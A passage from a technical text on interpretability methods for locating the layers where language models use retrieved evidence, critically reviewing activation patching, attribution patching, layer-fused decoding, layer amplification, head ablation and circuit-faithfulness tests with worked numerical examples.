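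A further test on the arithmetic problems avoided this weakness by replacing whole states. It replaced them after every layer at once, at all five positions between the sub-answer's equation and the token before the answer. In an invented example, one problem adds 1 to a sub-answer of 5, and its partner adds 2 to a sub-answer of 4, so both answers are 6. If the five positions carry the sub-answer, patching the partner's states into the first problem should make the model compute 1 + 4 and answer 5, which neither problem would give unpatched. The model gave the predicted answer in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the digit's own token.

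When both members of a pair have the same answer, the patch can't reveal whether the five positions carry a finished answer. In pairs with different answers, the same patch produced the partner's answer in about 8% of cases. This is below the 10% that Merin had set in advance for a positive finding, and Merin leaves the question open.

For the football prompt, we can likewise replace all the tokens between the evidence and the colon after every layer. If this leaves the answer as "Real Madrid" but replacing the evidence tokens changes it, the model must be passing the name directly from the passage to the colon.

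### When other components compensate

A patch at one location can fail because the same information takes a second route. Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention in Gemma-2-2B from the last token to the entity named in the question, in layers 11 to 16:

| What they blocked | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98 |
| Last token to the entity | 37 |
| Last token to the entity and to the token after it | 8 |
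| Last token to the entity, and the token after it to the entity | 6 |

Blocking only the last token's attention to the token after the entity lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Judging by this test alone, the token after the entity would seem irrelevant, but it supports more than a quarter of the answers when the last token's attention to the entity is also blocked. The last row shows that it gets the information from the entity itself.

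Later layers can also take over from earlier ones. Nemotron-3-Nano has two attention layers, 33 and 42, that turn the key into an answer. Kale and colleagues weakened the key before layer 33, then disabled one layer's heads at a time by holding them at outputs that did not depend on the key. Disabling layer 42 then lowered the answer's score by 0.51, compared with 0.38 in the undisturbed model, while disabling layer 33 lowered it by 0.28, compared with 0.74. Testing layer 42 only in the undisturbed model would therefore have understated what it can do. The key's effect fell across layer 33 and recovered before layer 42, mostly at recurrent layer 37, so a real model's curve can rise or fall more than once.

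Final-token patching is especially open to this because the receiving prompt keeps its own evidence. After one inserts the Madrid state at the colon, every later attention layer can still attend to "Inter Milan" in the passage and shift the output back toward the original answer. Minder and colleagues found a range of layers where patching the attention outputs made the donor's answer readable at the last token, but they then had to patch additional late layers that suppressed it. These late layers may be restoring the answer that fits the receiving prompt, rather than overriding the document with memory. Blocking the colon's attention to "Inter Milan" above the patched layer would help distinguish these explanations.

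This conflict also never arises in normal use, since no single document produces Real Madrid at the colon and Inter Milan in the passage. The patched run combines states that the model produced separately. Replacing only some directions of a state can even create a vector that no prompt produces, which may activate otherwise idle parts of the network. Kale and colleagues therefore checked how far the final states of several of their altered runs lay from natural ones. When they inserted a state one layer late, the share of unusual final states stayed close to that of undisturbed runs. They add that such checks can't guarantee that every inserted state is natural.

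### Gradient shortcuts

A complete sweep for one question in a 32-layer model takes 64 patched runs, 32 for each kind of patching. Testing every head separately is another matter. With 32 heads per layer and 100 token positions, there are 102,400 possible patches. *Attribution patching* estimates all of them from a few passes through the model. It computes how steeply the output measure changes with each state and multiplies this slope by the planned change $\delta$:

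$$\hat\Delta=\nabla_a M\cdot\delta$$

Here $a$ is the state, $M$ is the output measure as a function of it, and $\hat\Delta$ is the estimated effect of the patch. The estimate is accurate if the effect grows in a straight line as one applies more of the change. Often it doesn't. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta-\hat\Delta=\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta)$$

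where $\Delta$ is the true effect, $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, and $\Phi$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the size of the change.

Suppose that applying a fraction $t$ of a patch changes the output by $4t-3t^2$. The slope at the start is 4, so attribution patching predicts an effect of 4. The true effect of the full patch is $4-3=1$. Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the curvature term with the estimate:

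$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

In this example the ratio is $6/8=0.75$, which is a clear warning. Adding the curvature term to the estimate makes the ratio exactly 1, because the invented curve has no higher-order terms.

Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from the layers above the patched component, which respond non-linearly to the change. Less of it comes from the component itself, for instance from the bend in a neuron's activation function. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on the component alone made the estimates worse than no correction.

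Their own correction computes the curvature through the whole network and takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass. For large changes, they divide the patch into $K$ steps and correct each one, which reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$. Using five steps cut the error in Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%. They recommend screening all components with the uncorrected estimate, then correcting only those with a high reliability score.

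Exact patching is practical for whole layers, and attribution patching is poorly suited to them. Replacing an entire hidden state is a large change, so attribution patching's linear approximation can have a large error, and the nonlinearity of every layer above contributes to it. Attribution patching is more useful after the sweep has found an interval of layers, for choosing which heads in those layers to patch exactly.

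## Checking a claimed range of layers

A sweep over all layers produces a claim such as "this model carries the evidence to the answer in layers 12 to 18". One check is to test whether a decoding method that draws on those layers answers more questions correctly, as it should if the claim is right. But answers can improve for many reasons, so researchers also need to disable the components identified in the study, repeat the search on other questions and models, and try the procedure on a model whose mechanism is already known.

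### Fusing an intermediate layer with the last one

The decoding method of Sun and colleagues, *layer fused decoding*, first chooses a layer. For each candidate layer $l$, it applies the logit lens to the vector that enters the feed-forward block and to the vector that leaves it, then takes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

$$\text{IKS}_l=\text{JSD}\big(p_l^{\text{in}}\,\|\,p_l^{\text{out}}\big)$$

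IKS stands for "internal knowledge score", because Sun and colleagues assume that these blocks mainly add parametric knowledge. The method considers only even-numbered layers in the latter half of the model and picks the one with the lowest score. It then adds the log-probabilities from the chosen layer $i$ to those from the last layer $L$:

$$f(t)=\log p_i(t)+\log p_L(t)$$

Adding log-probabilities is the same as multiplying probabilities. Suppose the last layer gives "Barcelona" a probability of 0.5 and "Real" 0.4, while layer 24 gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The products are 0.05 and 0.20, so the model's answer changes from "Barcelona" to "Real".

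A filter removes tokens that the intermediate layer considers too unlikely. The threshold is the smaller of two numbers: a tenth of the last layer's highest log-probability, and its $s$-th highest log-probability. As printed, the first number can never be the smaller one, because log-probabilities are negative, so a tenth of the highest is closer to zero than any of them. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the code to see what the filter does.

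The table gives accuracy in percent. "Greedy" means ordinary decoding that always takes the most likely token. The next column shows accuracy with twelve irrelevant documents added to the prompt.

| Model | Questions | Greedy | Greedy, 12 irrelevant documents | Fused, random layer | Fused, chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Natural Questions | 57.5 | 63.8 | 59.3 | 59.5 |
| | HotpotQA | 42.4 | 44.5 | 43.1 | 45.3 |
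| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 61.3 | 58.1 | 62.7 | 63.6 |
| | HotpotQA | 58.8 | 54.6 | 60.1 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Natural Questions | 52.5 | 52.0 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| | HotpotQA | 38.8 | 46.1 | 37.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Natural Questions | 73.2 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 73.8 |
| | HotpotQA | 67.6 | 65.7 | 69.7 | 70.2 |

Fusing the chosen layer beats greedy decoding in every case in the table, but fusing a random layer often does nearly as well. For Llama2-7B on Natural Questions, a random layer gives about 90% of the gain. Sun and colleagues report that the chosen layer beats a random one by 3.11 points on average. About three quarters of that advantage comes from DeepSeek-7B, where fusing a random layer often hurts performance. For the other three models, the advantage averages about one point.

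Restricting the choice to the first half of the layers removed most of the gain, and in DeepSeek-7B it lowered accuracy on Natural Questions to 38.7%. This fits the claim that early layers make little use of the document, but it would also happen if they used it heavily, because the logit lens gives poor predictions from early layers and the method would mix them into a good one.

Sun and colleagues also fused one fixed layer for every question. In Llama2-7B, the best fixed layers were 24 to 26 on Natural Questions and 22 on HotpotQA, while attention to the evidence peaked at layer 21 on both. These results are compatible because a name that arrives at layer 21 may need a few more layers before the output matrix can decode it, so the most useful layer for decoding may come after the layer that brings in the evidence. The automatic choice clustered around layer 26 on Natural Questions and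 fell 1.8 points short of the best fixed layer there, almost as much as it gained over greedy decoding.

### Other reasons for better answers

Sun and colleagues choose the layer from a single prompt by looking for a feed-forward block that changes the readout very little. They make this choice without comparing the prompt with and without the evidence. The block may add little parametric knowledge, as they intend, or it may add little of anything the lens can detect. An improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't test the similarity curves that motivated the method.

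Multiplying two imperfect predictions can also help, just as averaging two forecasts can, whichever layers the predictions come from. Random layers worked well in three of the four models, which suggests that this effect accounts for part of the gain.

The scoring may favour longer answers too. Sun and colleagues count a response as accurate if it includes the reference answer. In three of the five examples they print, greedy decoding gives a short wrong phrase and the fused method gives a whole sentence. Asked which studio Riot Games acquired, Llama2-7B without fusion answered "Riot Sydney", the studio's later name. With fusion, it reproduced most of the sentence from the document, which contains both the correct "Wargaming Sydney" and "Riot Sydney". A score that required the exact name, or penalised extra words, would show whether the model had chosen the right one.

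The results with irrelevant documents are another reason for caution. Sun and colleagues intended fusion to provide the benefit of adding such documents without lengthening the prompt. Adding twelve of them helped Llama2-7B on both question sets in the table but hurt Mistral-7B on all four in the study, cutting its accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 53.9% to 28.0%. Fusion helped both models. On Natural Questions, it added 2.0 points for Llama2-7B without the irrelevant documents and 2.4 points with them. If both methods strengthened the same use of the evidence, fusion should add less when the irrelevant documents are present.

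A more informative test would also apply fusion to the evidence-removed prompts. If fusion works by preserving the document's answer, it should make "Real Madrid" more likely only when the document names Real Madrid, and "Inter Milan" more likely when the document names Inter Milan. A method that only sharpens the prediction or lengthens the answer would not produce this pattern.

### Amplifying one layer

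Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from a similar observation in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*. When Llama-3.1-8B is given the false statement "Apple A5 is developed by Google" and asked who created the A5, the logit lens shows "Google" ranked first at layer 26, but the model outputs "Apple". Their method, context-aware layer enhancement, selects one layer and strengthens its hidden state.

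They select the layer in two ways. The supervised version tries every layer on 500 labelled questions and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. The unsupervised version, which needs no answers, runs the model with and without the context, measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two conditions at each layer, and keeps the layer with the highest average. Running the model without the context removes the whole document, not just the evidence, so the peak may partly reflect the change of task.

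The enhancement multiplies the hidden state $h_l$ by $\alpha$, with $\alpha=5$ on CounterFact, a set of simple facts, and $\alpha=3$ on the other question sets. A second variant adds $h_l$ again to the states of the next one or three layers.

At first sight, multiplying a vector by five should do nothing, because the model rescales it before the next attention block. Yuan and colleagues show why it has an effect. The next block gets the same input as before and adds an output of the same size, but now adds it to a vector five times as long. Every later layer's contribution therefore counts for less. In an invented example, the state at layer 26 favours "Real" over "Barcelona" by 1, and the layers above push the difference down by 2, so the model answers "Barcelona" by a margin of 1. With the state multiplied by five, the difference is $5-2=3$ and the answer is "Real". (This ignores how the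 later layers respond to their altered input.)

So amplifying a layer works much like partly switching off the layers above it. The comparison with *early exit*, which decodes from the best single layer and drops the rest, supports this reading. On CounterFact, the share of answers that matched exactly was:

| Model | Unmodified | Early exit | IRCAN | Amplified layer (supervised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
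| Llama2-7B | 54.3 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.7 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 71.9 | 76.6 | 79.2 |

Early exit alone achieves 61% to 80% of the gain from amplification, depending on the model. Nearly all of the improvement is on facts the model couldn't supply from memory. For Llama2-7B, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 69.6% on those facts and from 90.9% to 91.3% on the others. This difference is better evidence of a link to context use than an overall gain would be. It still doesn't show that the amplified layer brought the evidence in, because a name that arrived at layer 17 is also present in the state at layer 26.

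Amplifying only the attention output or only the feed-forward output of a layer in Llama2-7B helped little and often did harm. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this upsets a finely balanced attention mechanism or strengthens all stored knowledge at once. A simpler explanation is that neither change weakens the layers above very much.

The selected layers are less stable than the gains. In each cell below, the first number is the layer with the best validation accuracy and the second is the layer with the largest divergence:

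| Questions | Llama2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 26, 26 | 28, 25 | 25, 25 | 32, 39 |
| NQ-Swap | 15, 26 | 19, 23 | 15, 25 | 29, 25 |
| SQuAD | 22, 26 | 26, 26 | 25, 27 | 36, 38 |
| StrategyQA | 22, 21 | 30, 25 | 22, 30 | 35, 36 |

NQ-Swap takes documents from Natural Questions and replaces the answer with another name. This moves the best layer to amplify in Llama2-7B from 26 to 15, although the divergence is still highest at layer 26. On NQ-Swap, amplifying layer 15 gives 63.8% and amplifying layer 26 gives 58.8%, compared with 53.7% for the unmodified model. One likely reason is that weakening the upper layers helps more when the document contradicts the model's memory, and amplifying layer 15 weakens all seventeen of them. But those include the layers that, according to Sun and colleagues, bring in the evidence. If that is what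 these layers do, weakening them should have made the answers worse.

### Disabling the located components

A more direct check is to disable the components a study has identified and compare the effect with that of disabling others. Li and colleagues masked the ten attention heads that their method, ARC-JSD, ranked highest and measured how much the model's response distribution changed. Over all their models and question sets, the divergence was 2.23 ± 0.12, compared with 1.53 ± 0.76 for ten random heads.

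The difference is in the expected direction, but random heads produce more than two thirds of the effect. Li and colleagues don't say what the ± values are. If they are standard deviations and the random results are roughly normal, about 18% of random sets would disturb the response more than the located heads do on average. The random heads presumably come from the whole model, while the located ones are mostly in the higher layers. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the located ones would test the choice of heads rather than the choice of depth. A large divergence also doesn't show that the model lost the document's answer.

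They also removed each head and feed-forward block of Qwen2-1.5B in turn. Removing higher-scoring components tended to cause a larger drop in how often ARC-JSD found the right sentence, not in how often the model answered correctly. The test covers one model and one question set.

A third test turned the located components down instead of off. On 200 HotpotQA questions that Qwen2-7B had not answered truthfully, Li and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the top five attention heads and feed-forward blocks by

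$$0.7+0.3\times\text{sigmoid}(G)$$

whenever $G$ was negative. Here $G$ is the component's *semantic gain*: how much closer the token read from the residual stream gets to the response token once the component has added its output. It is a difference between two cosines, so it can't fall below −2, and the factor lies between about 0.74 and 0.85.

| Components turned down | Unsupported answers (%) | Factual F1 |
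|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 76.1 |
| Five located | 8.2 | 75.9 |
| Five random | 12.7 | 69.4 |

An answer counts as unsupported here if it contradicts the reference answer even though the sentence ARC-JSD picked contained the reference answer. This is the strongest of the three tests because the random control shows that the benefit doesn't come from weakening components at random. But a fall of 5.2 points is only about ten questions out of 200. If the two conditions are treated as independent samples, the standard error is about 3 points, so the 95% interval would include zero. A paired comparison on the same questions could be more precise, and Li and colleagues would have the data for one.

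Another odd result is that weakening components that supposedly carry the evidence makes answers better supported. This happens because the rule for $G$ weakens a component only when that component pushes the model away from the response. The test therefore supports the claim that the located components influence the answer, but it doesn't show that they carry information from the document.

### Comparing a ranking with itself

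Li and colleagues also offer a rank correlation as support. They rank the layers by ARC-JSD score and by semantic gain, then average the two rankings into a "consensus". They correlate each ranking's top ten with the consensus, using only the layers that both lists contain. The printed coefficients run from 6.65 to 8.06. A rank correlation can't exceed 1, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place and the values are 0.665 to 0.806.

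Even then they mean little, because half of the consensus is the ranking it is being compared with. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two original rankings over all layers. The correlation $c$ between either of them and their average is

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

If the rankings are unrelated, $r=0$ and $c\approx 0.71$. Solving for $r$ gives $r=2c^2-1$, so coefficients of 0.665 and 0.806 would correspond to correlations of −0.12 and 0.30 between the two measures. These figures are only approximate because the coefficients were restricted to layers in both top tens. The stated significance levels test whether the correlation differs from 0, but two unrelated rankings would already give about 0.7. Correlating the two rankings directly over all layers would avoid this problem.

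### Agreement across questions, models and removals

A range found on one set of questions should predict the result on another. One can test this by fixing the thresholds, finding the range on the first set, and applying it unchanged to the second. A range found by replacing the club's name should also stand out when one instead blocks attention to the name. Between models, one can at most predict a relative depth and check whether the new model's range falls there.

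Agreement between two studies is weak evidence if it was likely to happen by chance. If two studies of a 32-layer model each picked seven consecutive layers at random, their ranges would share at least five layers 18% of the time. If both picked only from the latter half of the model, this would happen 44% of the time. Sun and colleagues' method searches only the latter half, so part of the agreement between its choices and the best fixed layer is due to that restriction.

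Even if different ways of removing the evidence give the same range of layers, the range still needs to be checked on an independent set of questions. Otherwise, an oddity of the original questions, such as evidence that is always in the first sentence, will affect the results for every kind of removal.

### Uncertainty over questions and layers

Sun and colleagues draw 95% confidence intervals around their similarity curves. These intervals show how precisely they know the average at each layer, but a claim about a range also needs an interval for each of its two boundaries. The *bootstrap* provides these by drawing as many questions as the original set contains, at random with replacement, finding the range again with the same rule, and repeating this a thousand times. The range might start at layer 12 in 71% of the repetitions, at layer 13 in 24% and at layer 11 in 5%.

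These draws must keep all runs of one question together, because three control removals for the same question are not three independent questions. Several questions about the same match report should also count as one unit. In a related check, Yuan and colleagues drew their validation set 20 times and recorded how often the most common layer was chosen. With 500 questions the choice was stable, but the results on NQ-Swap show that a stable choice on one question set may be wrong for another.

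For a test of dozens of layers, the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and their errors go together. A permutation test takes this into account. With one evidence span and three matched controls per question:

1. For each question, pick one of the four spans at random and treat it as the evidence.
2. Compute the average corrected effect at every layer and divide it by its standard error.
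3. Record the largest value over all layers.
4. Repeat this a thousand times.

A layer passes if its real value exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima. Without the division in the second step, the noisiest layers, often the last ones, would determine the threshold for all the others.

Choosing the best layer and reporting its score on the same questions inflates the score, because the highest score among many layers is usually due partly to chance. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by selecting the layer on separate questions. Sun and colleagues appear to choose their best fixed layers by accuracy on the test questions, so the true gap between the automatic choice and a fixed layer may be smaller than 1.8 points.

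### Models whose mechanism is known

All these checks compare one estimate with another. Testing whether a procedure gives the right answer requires a model in which the answer is known. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten small models from InterpBench, a collection of partly artificial transformers with specified computations. They also used four language-model tasks for which earlier studies had published a *circuit*, the set of components and connections thought to perform the task.

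Researchers usually judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*. They replace the signals from everything outside it and measure how close the output stays to the intact model's. The replacement can be a signal from another prompt (*resampling*), an average signal or zero. Geng and colleagues tested whether the better of two equal-sized circuits also scores higher on faithfulness. "Better" meant agreeing more often with the intact model's answers on new prompts or, for one task, giving more valid answers. They made alternative circuits by swapping components of the known ones for others, and used only resampling for this comparison.

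When the score also used resampling, it ranked the worse circuit higher in up to 16.3% of pairs on a task. The choice of replacement could change this share a lot. In Greater-Than, where GPT-2 has to follow a year with a later one, the share rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zeros. In one InterpBench model, scoring with zeros ranked 71.7% of the altered circuits above the known mechanism, although the altered circuits matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

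The same happened with circuits that four automatic search methods had found. These are the shares of pairs in which the score preferred the worse circuit:

| Signals outside the circuit | Published language-model tasks (%) | InterpBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From another prompt | 18.0 | 8.7 |
| Average | 27.6 | 12.0 |
| Zero | 41.2 | 28.9 |

Two other measures of the output had the same problem, and all three often gave the same wrong ranking. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the altered inputs a circuit gets when everything around it changes. In 100 selected cases, they restored some of the intact model's signals outside the two circuits. In 96 of those cases, the score then ranked the better circuit first, including on new prompts. They tried up to 50 random sets of signals per case, so it would help to know how often such a search reverses a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues acknowledge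 that restored signals may also supply information the circuit wouldn't have computed. Their standard for "better" is also limited because it relies on resampling, and a circuit can match the answers without matching the mechanism.

Geng and colleagues test circuits rather than ranges of layers, but the same risk applies to ranges. Suppose one keeps the evidence's influence in layers 12 to 18 and removes it elsewhere, then does the same for layers 16 to 22. One range may score higher only because the removal disrupts it less. One should therefore compare ranges of equal width and repeat the comparison with at least two kinds of replacement. Given these results, zeros are the worst replacement, and signals from the Inter Milan prompt are probably better.

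Even a known mechanism must be carefully restated in the terms of the test. InterpBench specifies which components a model uses, while Geng and colleagues tested connections. When they copied only the listed connections, they lost some of what the components contribute. In one model, they had to expand 30 connections to 587 to reproduce the original behaviour. Someone testing layer ranges would likewise have to work out at which layers the known mechanism moves information between tokens.

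We can also create a known boundary inside an ordinary language model by blocking every later token's attention to the club's name in layers 1 to 9 for both the Madrid and Milan prompts. In a model with only ordinary attention, the states of all later tokens must then be identical in both runs through layer 9. Their cosine similarity must be 1, a probe must perform at chance, and no procedure should report a range that starts before layer 10. A procedure that fails this test has an error in its code or its controls. Passing shows only that the procedure handles an imposed boundary correctly, so the tests on models with known mechanisms are still necessary.

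### What to report

For others to judge a claim about a range of layers, a report has to state:

- the exact model, whether layer numbers start at 0 or 1, which vector was compared, and at which token
- how many questions the study began with, why it dropped any, and how often the model was right with and without the document
- how the evidence was removed, and how the control spans were chosen and matched
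- the rule that sets the two boundaries, and whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the results
- the spread of each boundary over questions, the number of layers tested, and the correction for that number
- what the intervention replaced, what it did to the answer's score, and what it did in other ranges of the same width
- every question set, model and kind of removal tried, including those where the range didn't hold
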